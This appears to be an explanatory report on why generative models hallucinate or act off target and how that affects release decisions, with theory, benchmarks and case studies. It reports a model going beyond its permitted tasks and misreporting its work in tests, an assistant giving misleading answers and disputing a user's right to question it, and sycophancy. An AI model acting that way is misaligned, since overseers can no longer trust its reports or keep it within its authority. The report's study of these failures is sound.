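# Hallucination and Off-Target Behaviour in Decisions to Deploy Generative Models

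## Why open-ended output makes release hard to judge

A generative model produces new text, images or actions, while a classifier picks from a fixed set of answers. A spam filter is a classifier that can go wrong in two ways, by letting spam through or by blocking a real message, and its maker can count both kinds of error before selling it. A chatbot that answers any question in free text can go wrong in ways nobody has listed, so its maker cannot count every kind of error beforehand.

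Two kinds of failure concern a company deciding whether to release a generative model. The model may hallucinate, presenting a plausible but false or unsupported statement as fact. It may also show off-target behaviour, which is output or action that departs from what the company intended, even without an attacker. Hallucination is strictly a kind of off-target behaviour, but it has its own name and literature because researchers understand its causes better.

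### How a model comes to behave as it does

A generative model learns from examples instead of following rules written by engineers. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 independent experts, an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections inside the model's network whenever the model makes a mistake in training. A large model has many billions of these strengths, which are called weights or parameters. When the finished model gives a strange answer, its developer cannot look up a line of code that explains it.

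Training has two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns the distribution of a large body of text, roughly which words tend to follow which others. The resulting base model can continue a document but is not yet much of an assistant. Post-training turns it into one by training it on example answers and by scoring its responses so that high-scoring kinds become more likely. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) note in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a theoretical paper from OpenAI and Georgia Tech, that developers often use post-training to reduce hallucination.

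After training, companies can still steer a model with a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that comes before the user's message. Either the developer, which trains the model, or the deployer, which offers it to users, can write one, and one company may be both. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) tried an early forerunner at the AI company Anthropic. They took pretrained models of up to 52 billion parameters and began each conversation with 4,600 words of text containing 14 fictional exchanges with a helpful assistant. Two of the researchers had written the text quickly, and none of the exchanges showed the assistant refusing a dangerous request. The models still often avoided harmful behaviour. This was welcome, but nobody had specified it, and the same method can also produce unwanted behaviour that nobody specified.

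To write an answer, a language model computes a probability for each possible next word and then picks one at random, usually from among the more likely ones. The same question can therefore get a different answer each time it is asked, so one good answer in testing is weak evidence that later answers will also be good.

### Hallucinations, and failures that resemble them

Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. All three are wrong, because his birthday is in autumn. These are extrinsic hallucinations, which contradict facts outside the prompt. The same model also produced intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the prompt itself. When asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials, though the word has only one.

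Researchers disagree about what counts as a hallucination. *HalluLens* (2025), a hallucination benchmark, defines extrinsic hallucination as output that is inconsistent with the training data, so an answer that was correct at training time but is now out of date does not count, even though it can still mislead a customer. An answer can also be true but unfaithful to the prompt. In an example from *The Map of Misbelief* (2025), a user supplies a text that dates Google's founding to 2001, and the model answers 1998. The answer is correct, but it is still an intrinsic hallucination because it contradicts the supplied text. This would be a fault for a law firm that wants contracts summarised but helpful to a student checking facts. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) notes that the choice of definition determines what a benchmark measures. Two companies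 can therefore both publish a low hallucination figure and mean different things by it.

GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that OpenAI had planned to release in October 2026, is a recent case of off-target behaviour that involves no false statement about the outside world. Rai (2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that in internal tests the model tended to go beyond its permitted tasks without checking back for instructions. In some tests it also misreported what it had done, and nobody had tricked it into either behaviour.

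That last condition separates off-target behaviour from misuse, in which a person sets out to get harm from a model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also treats the two separately, under malfunctions and malicious use. Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in March 2016, has features of both. According to the BBC's report *Tay*, the bot was denying the Holocaust within a day of its launch, and Microsoft took it offline and apologised, blaming a "coordinated attack by a subset of people". But Tay's replies drew on what strangers typed to it in public, and hostile strangers on Twitter were a familiar risk in 2016. Even though an attack set off the failure, it is still an open question whether Microsoft should have foreseen it.

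Hallucinations also differ from ordinary software bugs. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes faults that affected its Claude models. On 25 August 2025 engineers deployed a faulty configuration, and some users who wrote in English found Thai or Chinese characters in the replies. The company reversed the change on 2 September. Another fault sent requests to the wrong servers. It affected 0.8% of requests to one model at first and 16% in the worst hour, until a fix went out on 4 September. Engineers could date each fault, find its cause and fix it. They can't do the same when a model gives a false birthday, because the software is running exactly as they built it and there is no earlier change to undo.

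The bugs were still hard to find. Early complaints looked like the usual variation in user feedback, and Anthropic's evaluations missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. When output is open-ended, a server fault can go undetected for weeks, and a subtler flaw in the model could go undetected for longer.

### Predictable on average, unpredictable in particular

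Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022), also at Anthropic, gave an early account of the problem in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*. They argued that large generative models combine one very predictable property with three unpredictable ones, and that companies invest because of the predictable one even though all four affect the public.

The predictable property is smooth general scaling. Developers measure a model's overall quality by its loss, a number that falls as the model gets better at predicting text. Loss falls with the computing power C spent on training along a power law, roughly

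loss ≈ a × C^(−b)

where a and b are constants that developers estimate from smaller models. Each tenfold increase in computing power then cuts the loss by about the same fraction, provided that the model's size and its training data grow in proportion. Lower loss goes with better performance on many tasks, on average. A company can thus work out beforehand what a better model will cost and roughly how much better it will be, which is an unusual comfort in research.

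Specific abilities need not follow the smooth curve. Versions of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, with fewer than 6 billion parameters added three-digit numbers correctly less than 1% of the time, while the 13-billion version did so 8% of the time and the 175-billion version 80%. On a broad multiple-choice test where guessing scores 25%, small versions of DeepMind's Gopher scored under 30% and the full model scored 60%. Ganguli and colleagues compare this with weather, where a season's average is easier to forecast than any one day. They acknowledged having little evidence of how common such jumps are, but in their experience jumps occurred in a minority of tasks and were not especially rare. Even a minority matters for release, because a harmful ability absent from the small test models may be present in the large one that ships.

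Open-ended inputs also make release hard to judge. A model accepts text on any subject, so an ability can go unnoticed until somebody types the prompt that brings it out. AI Dungeon, a game built on GPT-3, offered fantasy role-play, and players soon found inputs that got it to discuss anything. "Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models" reports an experiment on a use that its authors oppose. They gave language models short descriptions of defendants from a Florida data set, with 50 solved examples, and asked whether each person would reoffend within two years. The models had not been trained for this task. The largest, with 52 billion parameters, was right 63% of the time, against 66% for COMPAS, a commercial risk-scoring tool. When the descriptions mentioned race, the model wrongly predicted reoffending for Black defendants at 2.21 times the rate for white ones; the ratio for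 COMPAS was 1.92. The paper warns that the data set has serious flaws and that in absolute terms the model made fewer such errors than COMPAS in both groups. The experiment does show that the model had acquired a contested skill, along with its bias, as a by-product of scale.

The remaining property is open-ended output. Even when the model, topic and wording are fixed, nobody can predict the output. The paper's example is a conversation with an assistant built on a 52-billion-parameter model of the kind Askell and colleagues had described. The user asked it to say something offensive, and it replied with a list of offences that other AI systems had supposedly committed, including IBM's Watson and Microsoft's Tay, instead of an insult. Both systems had run into real trouble, but the assistant described the wrong error for each and got the year right only for Tay. When the user asked whether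 it was sure, it gave misleading answers and challenged the user's authority to ask.

The exchange contains both failures. The list was off target, since the user had asked for something else. The details about Watson and Tay were hallucinations, and they were hard to catch because each was added to a true event. The reply to the user's doubt made matters worse, because a correction was the only safeguard left. This is one conversation, chosen to make a point, so it doesn't show how often such failures happened. It does show how hard such output can be to grade. A developer who wants a harmless assistant might prefer the evasive list to an insult and mark the first reply as a success. A test for offensive language alone would have passed the entire conversation.

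Some harms can be predicted. Ganguli and colleagues also had models of different sizes continue 1,000 text prompts, 25 times each, and scored the results with an automatic detector of rude or disrespectful language. Toxicity rose smoothly with model size and was as predictable as the loss. The detector has known biases, but developers can plan around a smooth trend in a harm. Harms that nobody has thought to measure are harder to plan for, and open-ended inputs and outputs guarantee that some will exist.

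Together, the four properties favour release because a forecast good enough to justify the investment is of little use for judging the risk. A search company can expect revenue if it knows that a model will improve enough queries, even if it doesn't know which ones, whereas harm comes from individual outputs. Testing a smaller model first does not solve this problem, since some of the most surprising abilities appear only at full size.

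### Motives, barriers and what has changed

Ganguli and colleagues named three motives for building and deploying large models. The economic motive follows from the scaling laws, which make development less of a research gamble and closer to an engineering project whose costs can be estimated. The scientific motive is that much new research, in medicine and law as well as computing, needs access to large models. The third motive is prestige, since a frontier model brings its maker publicity, helps it recruit and can serve national pride. Within about two years of GPT-3, organisations in the United States, Britain, China, South Korea and Israel had announced nine more language models of similar or greater size.

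Three barriers weighed against these motives. Training cost millions of dollars and took scarce engineering talent. Known safety problems, including invented facts, had no robust solution. The field also had no standards for safe deployment, so each developer made up its own policy. The paper likens the situation to "building the plane as it is taking off". High costs keep small organisations out, but unlike the other barriers, they do nothing to slow a company that has already paid, and arguably hurry it along.

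Some of this is out of date. GPT-3 cost an estimated several million dollars to train, whereas developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Recent gains have come more from post-training, and from extra computation while the model answers, than from size alone. The scaling curves of 2022 describe pretraining, so they now account for less of the improvement from one model to the next. Safety standards have also developed. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, and a few jurisdictions have begun to make such practices legal requirements, though most remain voluntary.

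The same survey finds that new capabilities still sometimes emerge unpredictably. It also describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that pre-release test results do not reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in the real world.

### What a company can do with a doubtful model

A company has to decide whether and how to release a model without being able to foresee everything it will do. It can launch to everyone at once or in stages, as Anthropic does when it sends changes to small "canary" groups first. A staged launch limits the damage and collects odd inputs that no tester would have invented. The company can also restrict uses by contract or by technical limits, although AI Dungeon's players showed how badly such restrictions can fail on an open-ended model.

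A company can also delay a release, as OpenAI did with Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told reporters that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorisation and on reporting its work to users, according to Rai. After a launch, a company can roll back to an earlier version or withdraw the system altogether, as Microsoft did with Tay. Its choice among these options depends on its launch review and on what its rivals have just released.

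The later choices are not open to every developer. Those who publish a model's weights for anyone to download can stop offering it themselves, but they cannot undo the launch for people who already have a copy.

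## How pretraining produces false statements

A model that invents a birthday is working as built, so the explanation must lie in what training rewards. In "Why Language Models Hallucinate", Kalai and colleagues prove that pretraining on an error-free corpus would still tend to yield a base model that states falsehoods. The result is not trivial, because a model could avoid falsehoods by answering "I don't know" to everything or by only reciting passages from a flawless corpus. But neither model would match the distribution of language, which is the goal of pretraining.

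### From judging answers to writing them

The argument starts from a yes-or-no task called Is-It-Valid, in which a classifier labels each example as valid or as an error. Every plausible text that a model might produce on a subject belongs either to the valid texts, V, or to the errors, E. Half the test examples come from the training text, which is assumed to be valid, and the other half are errors picked uniformly at random.

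Any language model can do this job, because it assigns a probability to every text. The rule is to label a text valid if its probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, and to label it an error otherwise. The share of examples that this rule gets wrong is the misclassification rate. It sets a floor under the errors in the model's own writing:

error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

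The error rate is the probability that a text the model generates is an error. |V| is the number of valid texts, so |V|/|E| is small whenever there are many more ways to be wrong than to be right. The last term, δ, is the gap between the share of the training text that has a probability above the 1/|E| threshold and the share of the model's own output that does.

The factor of 2 comes from counting the classifier's mistakes. If the model gives an error a probability above the threshold, that adds 1/(2|E|) to the misclassification rate, because the error is one of |E| that make up half the test. The model generates the same error with a probability of more than 1/|E|, which is more than twice as much. If a share q of the training text falls below the threshold, the classifier wrongly rejects all of it, which adds q/2 to the misclassification rate. The model's own output must then fall below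 the threshold with a probability of at least q − δ. Valid texts can account for at most |V|/|E| of that probability, since there are only |V| of them and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so the rest must come from errors.

Spelling has patterns that a classifier can learn, so its misclassification rate is close to zero and the bound does not force the model to make spelling errors. For statements with no pattern, a classifier does little better than chance, so its misclassification rate is near 1/2 and the bound implies an error rate close to 1. The proof does not depend on the model predicting one word at a time or on any particular network design.

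### Why δ tends to be small

A large δ would make the bound uninformative, because a badly calibrated model can avoid errors. A model is calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right, just as a forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days they gave a 30% chance of rain. δ measures how far a model departs from a weak form of calibration, tested at a single threshold.

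Pretraining minimises a loss, the average of −log(probability) over the training texts, and this pushes δ down. Suppose that 60% of the training text lies above the threshold but the model puts 70% of its probability there, so that δ is 0.1. Scaling those probabilities down a little, and the others up to compensate, would lower the loss. Kalai and colleagues show that the slope of the loss under this adjustment has magnitude δ. Because training lowers the loss, a model flexible enough to make the adjustment should end up with δ close to zero.

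A small δ does not require much knowledge, since a model that gives every text the same probability has a δ of zero. Measurements on OpenAI's GPT-4 fit the theory. The pretrained model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, and reinforcement learning in post-training then made it less so. The bound therefore applies directly to base models and only loosely to the assistants that companies release.

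### Facts that appear only once

Birthdays are the standard example of facts without a pattern, since knowing a million people's birthdays does not help predict another person's. The formal analysis makes the strong assumption that the correct answer to each question is picked at random from the possible answers, independently of every other question, and can be written in only one way. "I don't know" also counts as a valid answer and may appear in the training data.

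Under this assumption the error rate depends on the singleton rate, the share of training examples whose question appears with an answer exactly once. The idea comes from Alan Turing's estimate of "missing mass", the probability that the next observation will be something new. If a birdwatcher has logged 1,000 birds and 50 of them belong to species logged only once, Turing's estimate is a 5% chance that the next bird is a new species. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, connected the estimate to hallucination, calling the singletons "monofacts". The 2025 theorem adds prompts and abstention. With a probability of at least 99%, any training method that sees N examples produces a model for which

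error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here |E| is the smallest number of wrong answers for any question. Suppose that 20% of the birthday examples in a corpus are singletons. A birthday question has 364 wrong answers, so the second term is 2/364, or about 0.0055. With N = 100 million, the third term is about 0.0146. For a perfectly calibrated model δ is 0, so at least 0.20 − 0.0055 − 0.0146, or about 18%, of the model's responses about birthdays will be false.

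A companion result shows that the floor is close to the best possible, because some calibrated model has an error rate of at most about 20.1% on the same figures. The floor falls as the corpus shrinks, to about 8% with a million examples and below zero with 10,000, where it gives no information.

The theorem uses the birthdays mentioned only once in the corpus just to estimate how many birthdays the corpus left out. A model may have memorised the once-mentioned birthdays and get them right. But a calibrated model has also learned that new people with definite birthdays keep appearing in text, so it produces them too, and each date it invents has a 1 in 365 chance of being right. Adding some "I don't know" answers to the training text does not remove this pressure to invent dates.

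The error rate also weights each question by how often it occurs in training. Kalai and colleagues call it unrealistic to assume that users ask the same mix of questions, and they expect more errors when the mix differs.

### How well the prediction holds up

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, ran the first experiments on the singleton prediction. They began with bigram models, which choose each item in a sequence based only on the previous one. They trained each model on 10,000 film records listing an actor, co-star, title, director, genre and year, and controlled how often records repeated. As the singleton rate rose from 0% to 100%, the share of generated records that were false rose from about 0% to about 50%. The false share rose more slowly than the singleton rate, but miscalibration also rose, and the bound subtracts it.

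They then fine-tuned four older language models, versions of T5 and GPT-2, on synthetic biographies. Fewer singletons again meant fewer hallucinations. They also deliberately worsened the models' calibration by repeating some examples. Repeating 5% of the examples ten times late in training cut T5-Small's hallucinations by roughly 40%. Its accuracy held steady, though it would have kept improving slowly with ordinary training. In the GPT-2 models, late repetition increased hallucinations, while early repetition cut them by 8–10%.

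The direction of the effect looks solid, but the size is uncertain. The coefficients varied considerably between models, so Miao and Kearns did not treat the bound as an equation to verify. The models were small, the biographies were invented, and Kalai and Vempala themselves reviewed the paper for its journal. The 18% figure is still a calculation, not a measurement of a commercial model.

In *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) object that Kalai and Vempala treated all unseen statements as equally likely to be true, which would make scientific discovery by a model practically impossible. In science, some untested statements are much more plausible than others, and a model that proposes a plausible one will sometimes be right. If such statements have a one-in-ten chance of being true, the model produces on average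 nine falsehoods for each discovery.

Uzunoglu and colleagues trained models on materials science and gene regulation with controlled singleton rates, then tested whether the models could produce results that postdated their knowledge. Models trained with more singletons consistently made more discoveries, but repeated training, which worsened calibration, weakened this relationship. A developer that repeats examples to suppress hallucinations, as Miao and Kearns did, may also lose some good guesses.

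Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) raise another difficulty for their own theory in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the version published in *Nature*. Models rarely get country capitals wrong, as the theory predicts for facts that appear many times. References to books and articles should behave the same way, since a publication usually turns up on personal pages, in CVs and in other papers. Yet invented references have been a prominent kind of hallucination. This does not contradict the theorem, which sets only a minimum error rate, but it shows that a low singleton rate does not guarantee accuracy. They suggest that this happens because a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does.

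### Errors that rarity does not explain

A model can be too weak to represent the task, however much data it has. Kalai and colleagues illustrate this with trigram models, which predict each word using only the two words before it. To complete "She lost it and was completely out of", such a model uses only "out of", so its predictions for "her mind" and "his mind" don't depend on the pronoun at the start. If half the prompts begin with "She" and half with "He", it will be wrong at least half the time.

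DeepSeek-V3's miscount of the Ds in "DEEPSEEK" is a modern example of a false statement. Language models process text as tokens, which are often several letters long, and this word is split into D, EEP, SEE and K. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that works through intermediate steps before answering, spells the word out letter by letter and counts correctly. Since the two models presumably had similar training data, the error probably comes from how DeepSeek-V3 handles the task.

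A model may also have the relevant knowledge and fail to use it, and a low singleton rate does not prevent this. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026), Hu, Tong and colleagues described a scientist in terms that fitted two similar people, then added a fact that ruled one of them out. Across 2,925 such questions, eight model configurations chose the wrong person between 2.5% and 37.23% of the time. Many errors occurred even when the model correctly answered separate questions about the relevant facts. Hu and colleagues think a common association can override a rarer but decisive detail. In their example, a model picks Einstein over Fermi even though the prompt says the physicist did *not* formulate special relativity.

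Kalai and colleagues list three further causes:

- Errors in the data. Large corpora contain falsehoods, and base models reproduce some of them. Post-training reduces certain kinds, such as common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.
- Unfamiliar prompts. A question unlike the training text, such as whether a pound of feathers or a pound of lead is heavier, can draw a wrong answer from some models.
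- Computational hardness. If a user asks for the decryption of a securely encrypted message, no feasible amount of computation will find it, and the only safe response is to abstain.

### The dispute over inevitability

In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) argue that every language model must hallucinate on some inputs. In their formal world, every question has exactly one correct output, and a model is any program that always finishes with an answer. A model hallucinates if, at every stage of its training, it gets at least one question wrong.

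Their proof uses diagonalisation, the method Georg Cantor used to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. They list every model, at every stage of training, as model 0, model 1 and so on, and list every possible question in the same way. They then define the right answers so that the answer to question 0 differs from model 0's answer, the answer to question 1 differs from model 1's, and so on. Every model is therefore wrong at least once. If the right answer to each question differs from the answers of all the models up to that point in the list, every model is wrong infinitely often.

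The result holds for any architecture and any amount of data, but the proof uses a ground truth constructed so that the models get it wrong. It does not estimate how often a model will err on questions that people ask. It also treats "I don't know" as a mistake unless that is the single correct output.

Kalai and colleagues answer the claim that hallucination is inevitable with a counterexample. They describe a system that answers questions from a database, does arithmetic with a calculator, and says "I don't know" to everything else. It can give the chemical symbol for gold and the sum of 3 and 8, and it never states a falsehood. Such a system must be badly calibrated in the sense of δ, so they hold that hallucination is inevitable only for base models. They also accept, in OpenAI's summary of the work, that accuracy will never reach 100%, because some questions have no available answer.

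Others have taken positions in between. *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* (2025) rejects Xu's argument, partly because answering "I don't know" would avoid many of the supposedly inevitable errors, but reaches a similar conclusion because a model in use meets situations its training did not cover. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) accepts the computability argument but disputes its practical importance. Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, extend the case for inevitability with the halting problem, which asks whether a given program will ever stop running. No algorithm can answer this for every program, so any model that tries will be wrong infinitely often. But the model in their theorem can only answer yes or no, so it cannot abstain either.

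Much of the disagreement between Xu and colleagues and Kalai and colleagues is about the definition of hallucination. Xu and colleagues show that no model can know everything, which Kalai and colleagues do not dispute. It does not follow that a model must state falsehoods about what it doesn't know. Whether it must is the important question for release decisions, and the evidence on it favours Kalai and colleagues, though models vary widely. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* reports a test in which 57 models classified microbes with invented names and could answer "NA" for unknown species. GPT-5-nano wrongly supplied a classification for 0.5% of the names, and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct for 92%. Models can plainly abstain on such a narrow task, although the common practice of scoring them in ways that reward guessing discourages it.

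### What a model gives up to avoid errors

The database with a calculator avoids falsehoods by saying very little. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, find that a model cannot escape hallucination merely by giving up calibration if it produces any statements outside its training data. Under Kalai and Vempala's assumptions, a model that produces such statements hallucinates with high probability, and more data alone does not prevent this. Those assumptions are restrictive, however. A statement counts as true only if the source of the training text could have produced it, and all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. Uzunoglu and colleagues reject the second assumption.

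A separate line of theory reaches a related trade-off without that premise. A learner sees examples from an unknown "language", meaning the set of all valid strings, and must produce new valid strings knowing only that the language is on a possibly infinite list of candidates. Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan proved in 2024 that for any countable list, their algorithm produces only valid strings after seeing enough examples. But the algorithm covered less of the language as it became more reliable, and they left open whether any method could produce only valid strings while still covering the language broadly.

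In *On the Limits of Language Generation*, Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024) found that, for most lists of candidate languages, no method in a large class that includes next-token predictors can achieve breadth without also producing invalid strings. A model has breadth if, as its training data grow, it becomes able to produce every valid string it has not yet seen. A model in this class that avoids invalid strings must therefore lose some of the valid ones, a failure known as mode collapse. In the extreme case, a model that only ever outputs "I am a language model" makes no false statements but produces no other valid string.

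The result applies to learning with unlimited data, so it gives no error rate for a real product. It also assumes that the learner sees only valid examples. When Kalavasis and colleagues added negative examples, strings labelled as invalid, validity and breadth became compatible for every countable list. They take this as a sign that post-training feedback, which covers wrong outputs as well as right ones, could be crucial to reducing hallucinations without narrowing what the model can say.

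### Where a deployer should expect errors

A deployer usually cannot count the singletons in a model's training data, but it can consider how many independent texts are likely to state a given fact. Kalai and colleagues give dates in obituaries and details in the notes of town meetings as examples of probable singletons. The same reasoning applies to the careers of private individuals, a council's parking rules or the specifications of an obscure product. A hardware shop's chatbot will probably explain correctly how a drill works, but may well make up the battery voltage of a discontinued model.

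A model is more likely to misstate a fact that follows no pattern than a rare fact that follows one. It can add two numbers that never appeared together in its training data, because arithmetic has rules, but it cannot work out a warranty period or a planning deadline from general knowledge. If such details matter, the deployer can supply them through retrieval, which gives the model relevant documents when it answers. Answers on well-documented subjects still need checking when users want exact references or when the right answer depends on a detail that goes against a familiar association.

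## Why models guess instead of saying they do not know

Pretraining leaves a base model prone to inventing facts. Post-training could teach it to say when it does not know, but often fails to. In November 2025 Kalai and colleagues asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek what "PGGB" stands for. The models answered with "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", the name of an investment fund and "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three answers were wrong, and no model abstained or asked for more context.

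### How scoring rewards a guess

Most tests of language models give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has a 10% chance of guessing right, a guess earns 0.1 points on average and abstaining earns zero. Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is never the best choice under such scoring, whatever the model's beliefs about the question, because at least one of the plausible answers must have some chance of being right.

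Accuracy can therefore rank a less truthful model higher. On SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly, and almost never abstained. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and abstained on the remaining 63.2%. o4-mini had the higher accuracy, although it gave nearly four times as many wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues then told both models that only correct answers would count and that they should guess if unsure. GPT-5-mini's accuracy rose to 21.8%, against 20.2% for o4-mini, so its lower score had come from abstaining rather than from a lack of knowledge.

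Kalai and colleagues examined ten benchmarks from four influential leaderboards to see how common this kind of scoring is. Nine, including multiple-choice science questions (GPQA), software repair (SWE-bench) and expert-level questions from dozens of fields (Humanity's Last Exam), mark answers only as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade replies to real user chats on a ten-point scale. Its rubric gives 3 or 4 to a reply that does not help the user solve the problem, and 5 or 6 to a fair reply with flaws such as hallucinations, so an honest "I don't know" could score below an invented answer. Several of the ten benchmarks use language models as graders, which sometimes mark a long wrong answer as correct.

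The survey's ten benchmarks are a small sample, picked for their influence. HELM, the framework behind one of the leaderboards, contains hundreds of tests, and in some of them "I don't know" is the right answer. The survey also shows only what the tests reward. Kalai and colleagues did not train the same model under two scoring rules, so the effect of leaderboard scoring on released models is inferred. The inference is reasonable because developers use these scores to choose training data, methods and the version they ship.

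A separate hallucination test would not remove the incentive to guess, because abstaining would still lower a model's score on almost every other test. By contrast, a dedicated test can stop a model from starting too many replies with "Certainly", because dropping the word does not lower its scores on other tests. Web search does not remove the incentive either, since guessing is still the better strategy whenever the search finds nothing.

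### Putting a price on mistakes

Kalai and colleagues propose to add a confidence target, t, to the instructions of existing tests. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1−t) points. If a model's answer has a probability p of being right, its expected score is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. A model that is 60% sure gains 0.6 points on average by guessing under ordinary scoring. At t = 0.75 the penalty is 3, so the same guess is worth 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points, and the model should abstain. (The first version of the paper prints this penalty as 2, but the formula gives 3.) At t = 0.5 the penalty is 1, and at t = 0.9 it is 9.

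Exams have long penalised wrong answers, including India's JEE and NEET entrance exams and earlier versions of the American SAT. Hallucination researchers have used penalties too, but mostly without telling the model. Each penalty sets a confidence threshold, t, above which answering scores better on average than abstaining. If the penalty is hidden, a cautious model scores best at some thresholds and a less cautious one at others, and developers have no objective way to agree on the right threshold. Stating the penalty in the prompt makes one policy best at every threshold, which is to answer only when the chance of being right exceeds t. An auditor can check whether a model does this by comparing its accuracy and error rates across several values of t.

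Kalai and colleagues tested the idea in February 2026 by adding a simple safeguard to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered every SimpleQA question twice and abstained if it judged that its two answers disagreed. Under ordinary scoring, the safeguard lowered the accuracy of all four models by between 3 and 13 points, so a developer guided by accuracy would reject it. When the researchers stated the scoring rule in the prompt, the safeguard improved all four models' scores at penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9. At a penalty of 0, where abstaining is pointless, the safeguard instead picked the better of the two answers.

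Stating the penalty did not make the models good judges of their own knowledge. They abstained more as the penalty rose, but without the safeguard, all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, worse than a program that always printed "I don't know" would have scored.

The proposal has had little visible effect on the major benchmarks. The April 2026 version of the paper repeats the finding about the ten benchmarks and names none that has changed its scoring. Its closest example is the "net score" in Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6, which gives +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. That amounts to a confidence target of 0.5, but it is one company's own measure and doesn't change the public leaderboards. Humanity's Last Exam also publishes a calibration error, which compares a model's stated confidence with its accuracy. This doesn't measure hallucination, because a model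 that always answers wrongly and states 0% confidence would get a perfect calibration score.

Changing the benchmarks might not stop models from guessing in real use, because users rarely state a confidence threshold in their prompts. A model could learn to abstain only when the prompt includes a penalty for wrong answers.

### What human ratings add

Developers also train models on human judgements. In a common method, raters compare pairs of answers, and a second model learns to predict their choices. Developers then use its predictions as the reward signal for training the first model. The first model learns to produce more of whatever raters tend to like, whether or not it is true.

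*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (Müller, Steiger and colleagues, 2026) reviews research showing that people tend to prefer responses that agree with them, and that five deployed assistants were systematically sycophantic, meaning they told users what they wanted to hear. A model trained on such preferences may give up a correct answer when a user objects to it.

The evidence that raters reward confidence is less direct. Studies in the same review found that users rely too much on wrong answers that sound confident, and that they adjust their reliance when an answer expresses uncertainty. If raters react like users, they will score a confident guess above a hedged answer, and the reward signal will favour guessing. But people can notice bluffing when they look for it. Müller and colleagues had 193 participants try to provoke hallucinations and then rate the assistants on a scale from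 −1 to +1. Participants gave an average of 0.34 for factual accuracy but only 0.09 for honest presentation. Clearer instructions to raters might therefore weaken the preference for confidence, though the study did not test this.

Reward training also changes what a model's probabilities mean. Suppose a question has two plausible answers, one with a 60% chance of being right and the other with a 40% chance. The pretraining loss is lowest when the model gives them probabilities of 60% and 40%. If a right answer scores one point and a wrong answer scores zero, answering in those proportions scores 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52 points on average, while always giving the likelier answer scores 0.6. The reward therefore pushes the model to put almost all its probability on an answer that is wrong 40% of the time. This is consistent with GPT-4's loss of calibration during reinforcement learning.

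A database with a calculator is badly calibrated but never states a falsehood, so poor calibration is not always a fault. Whether a model guesses depends on what the reward favours. OpenAI's published specification for its models ranks a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, but Kalai and colleagues point out that it does not quantify the differences.

### A default to decline, and what switches it off

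Better incentives can only help if a model has some internal signal of what it knows, and research on the inside of these networks suggests that it does. Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced one such mechanism in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa, 2026) summarises it as a refusal circuit that is on by default. When a question names a person or thing that the model recognises, features that indicate a known entity suppress the circuit, and the model answers. (A feature is a pattern of activity inside the network that corresponds to some concept.) If the suppression misfires, for example because a name is familiar but the model knows little else about the person, the model answers without having the facts.

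Lindsey and colleagues tested this account by intervening on the mechanism, and they induced both refusals and hallucinations. These experiments are stronger evidence than a correlation because they show that the features help cause the behaviour.

Ferrando and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Awareness and Hallucinations in Language Models*, found a similar mechanism using sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activity down into separate features. Some of these features indicated whether the model recognised an entity, such as an athlete or a film. Steering the model along them could make it refuse to answer questions about entities it recognised.

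A model can recognise an entity without knowing the fact in question. A minor politician's name may appear hundreds of times in the training data, and their birthday once or never. A mechanism that responds mainly to the name would let the model answer in exactly the cases where pretraining leaves it most likely to be wrong.

### The commit-abstain circuit

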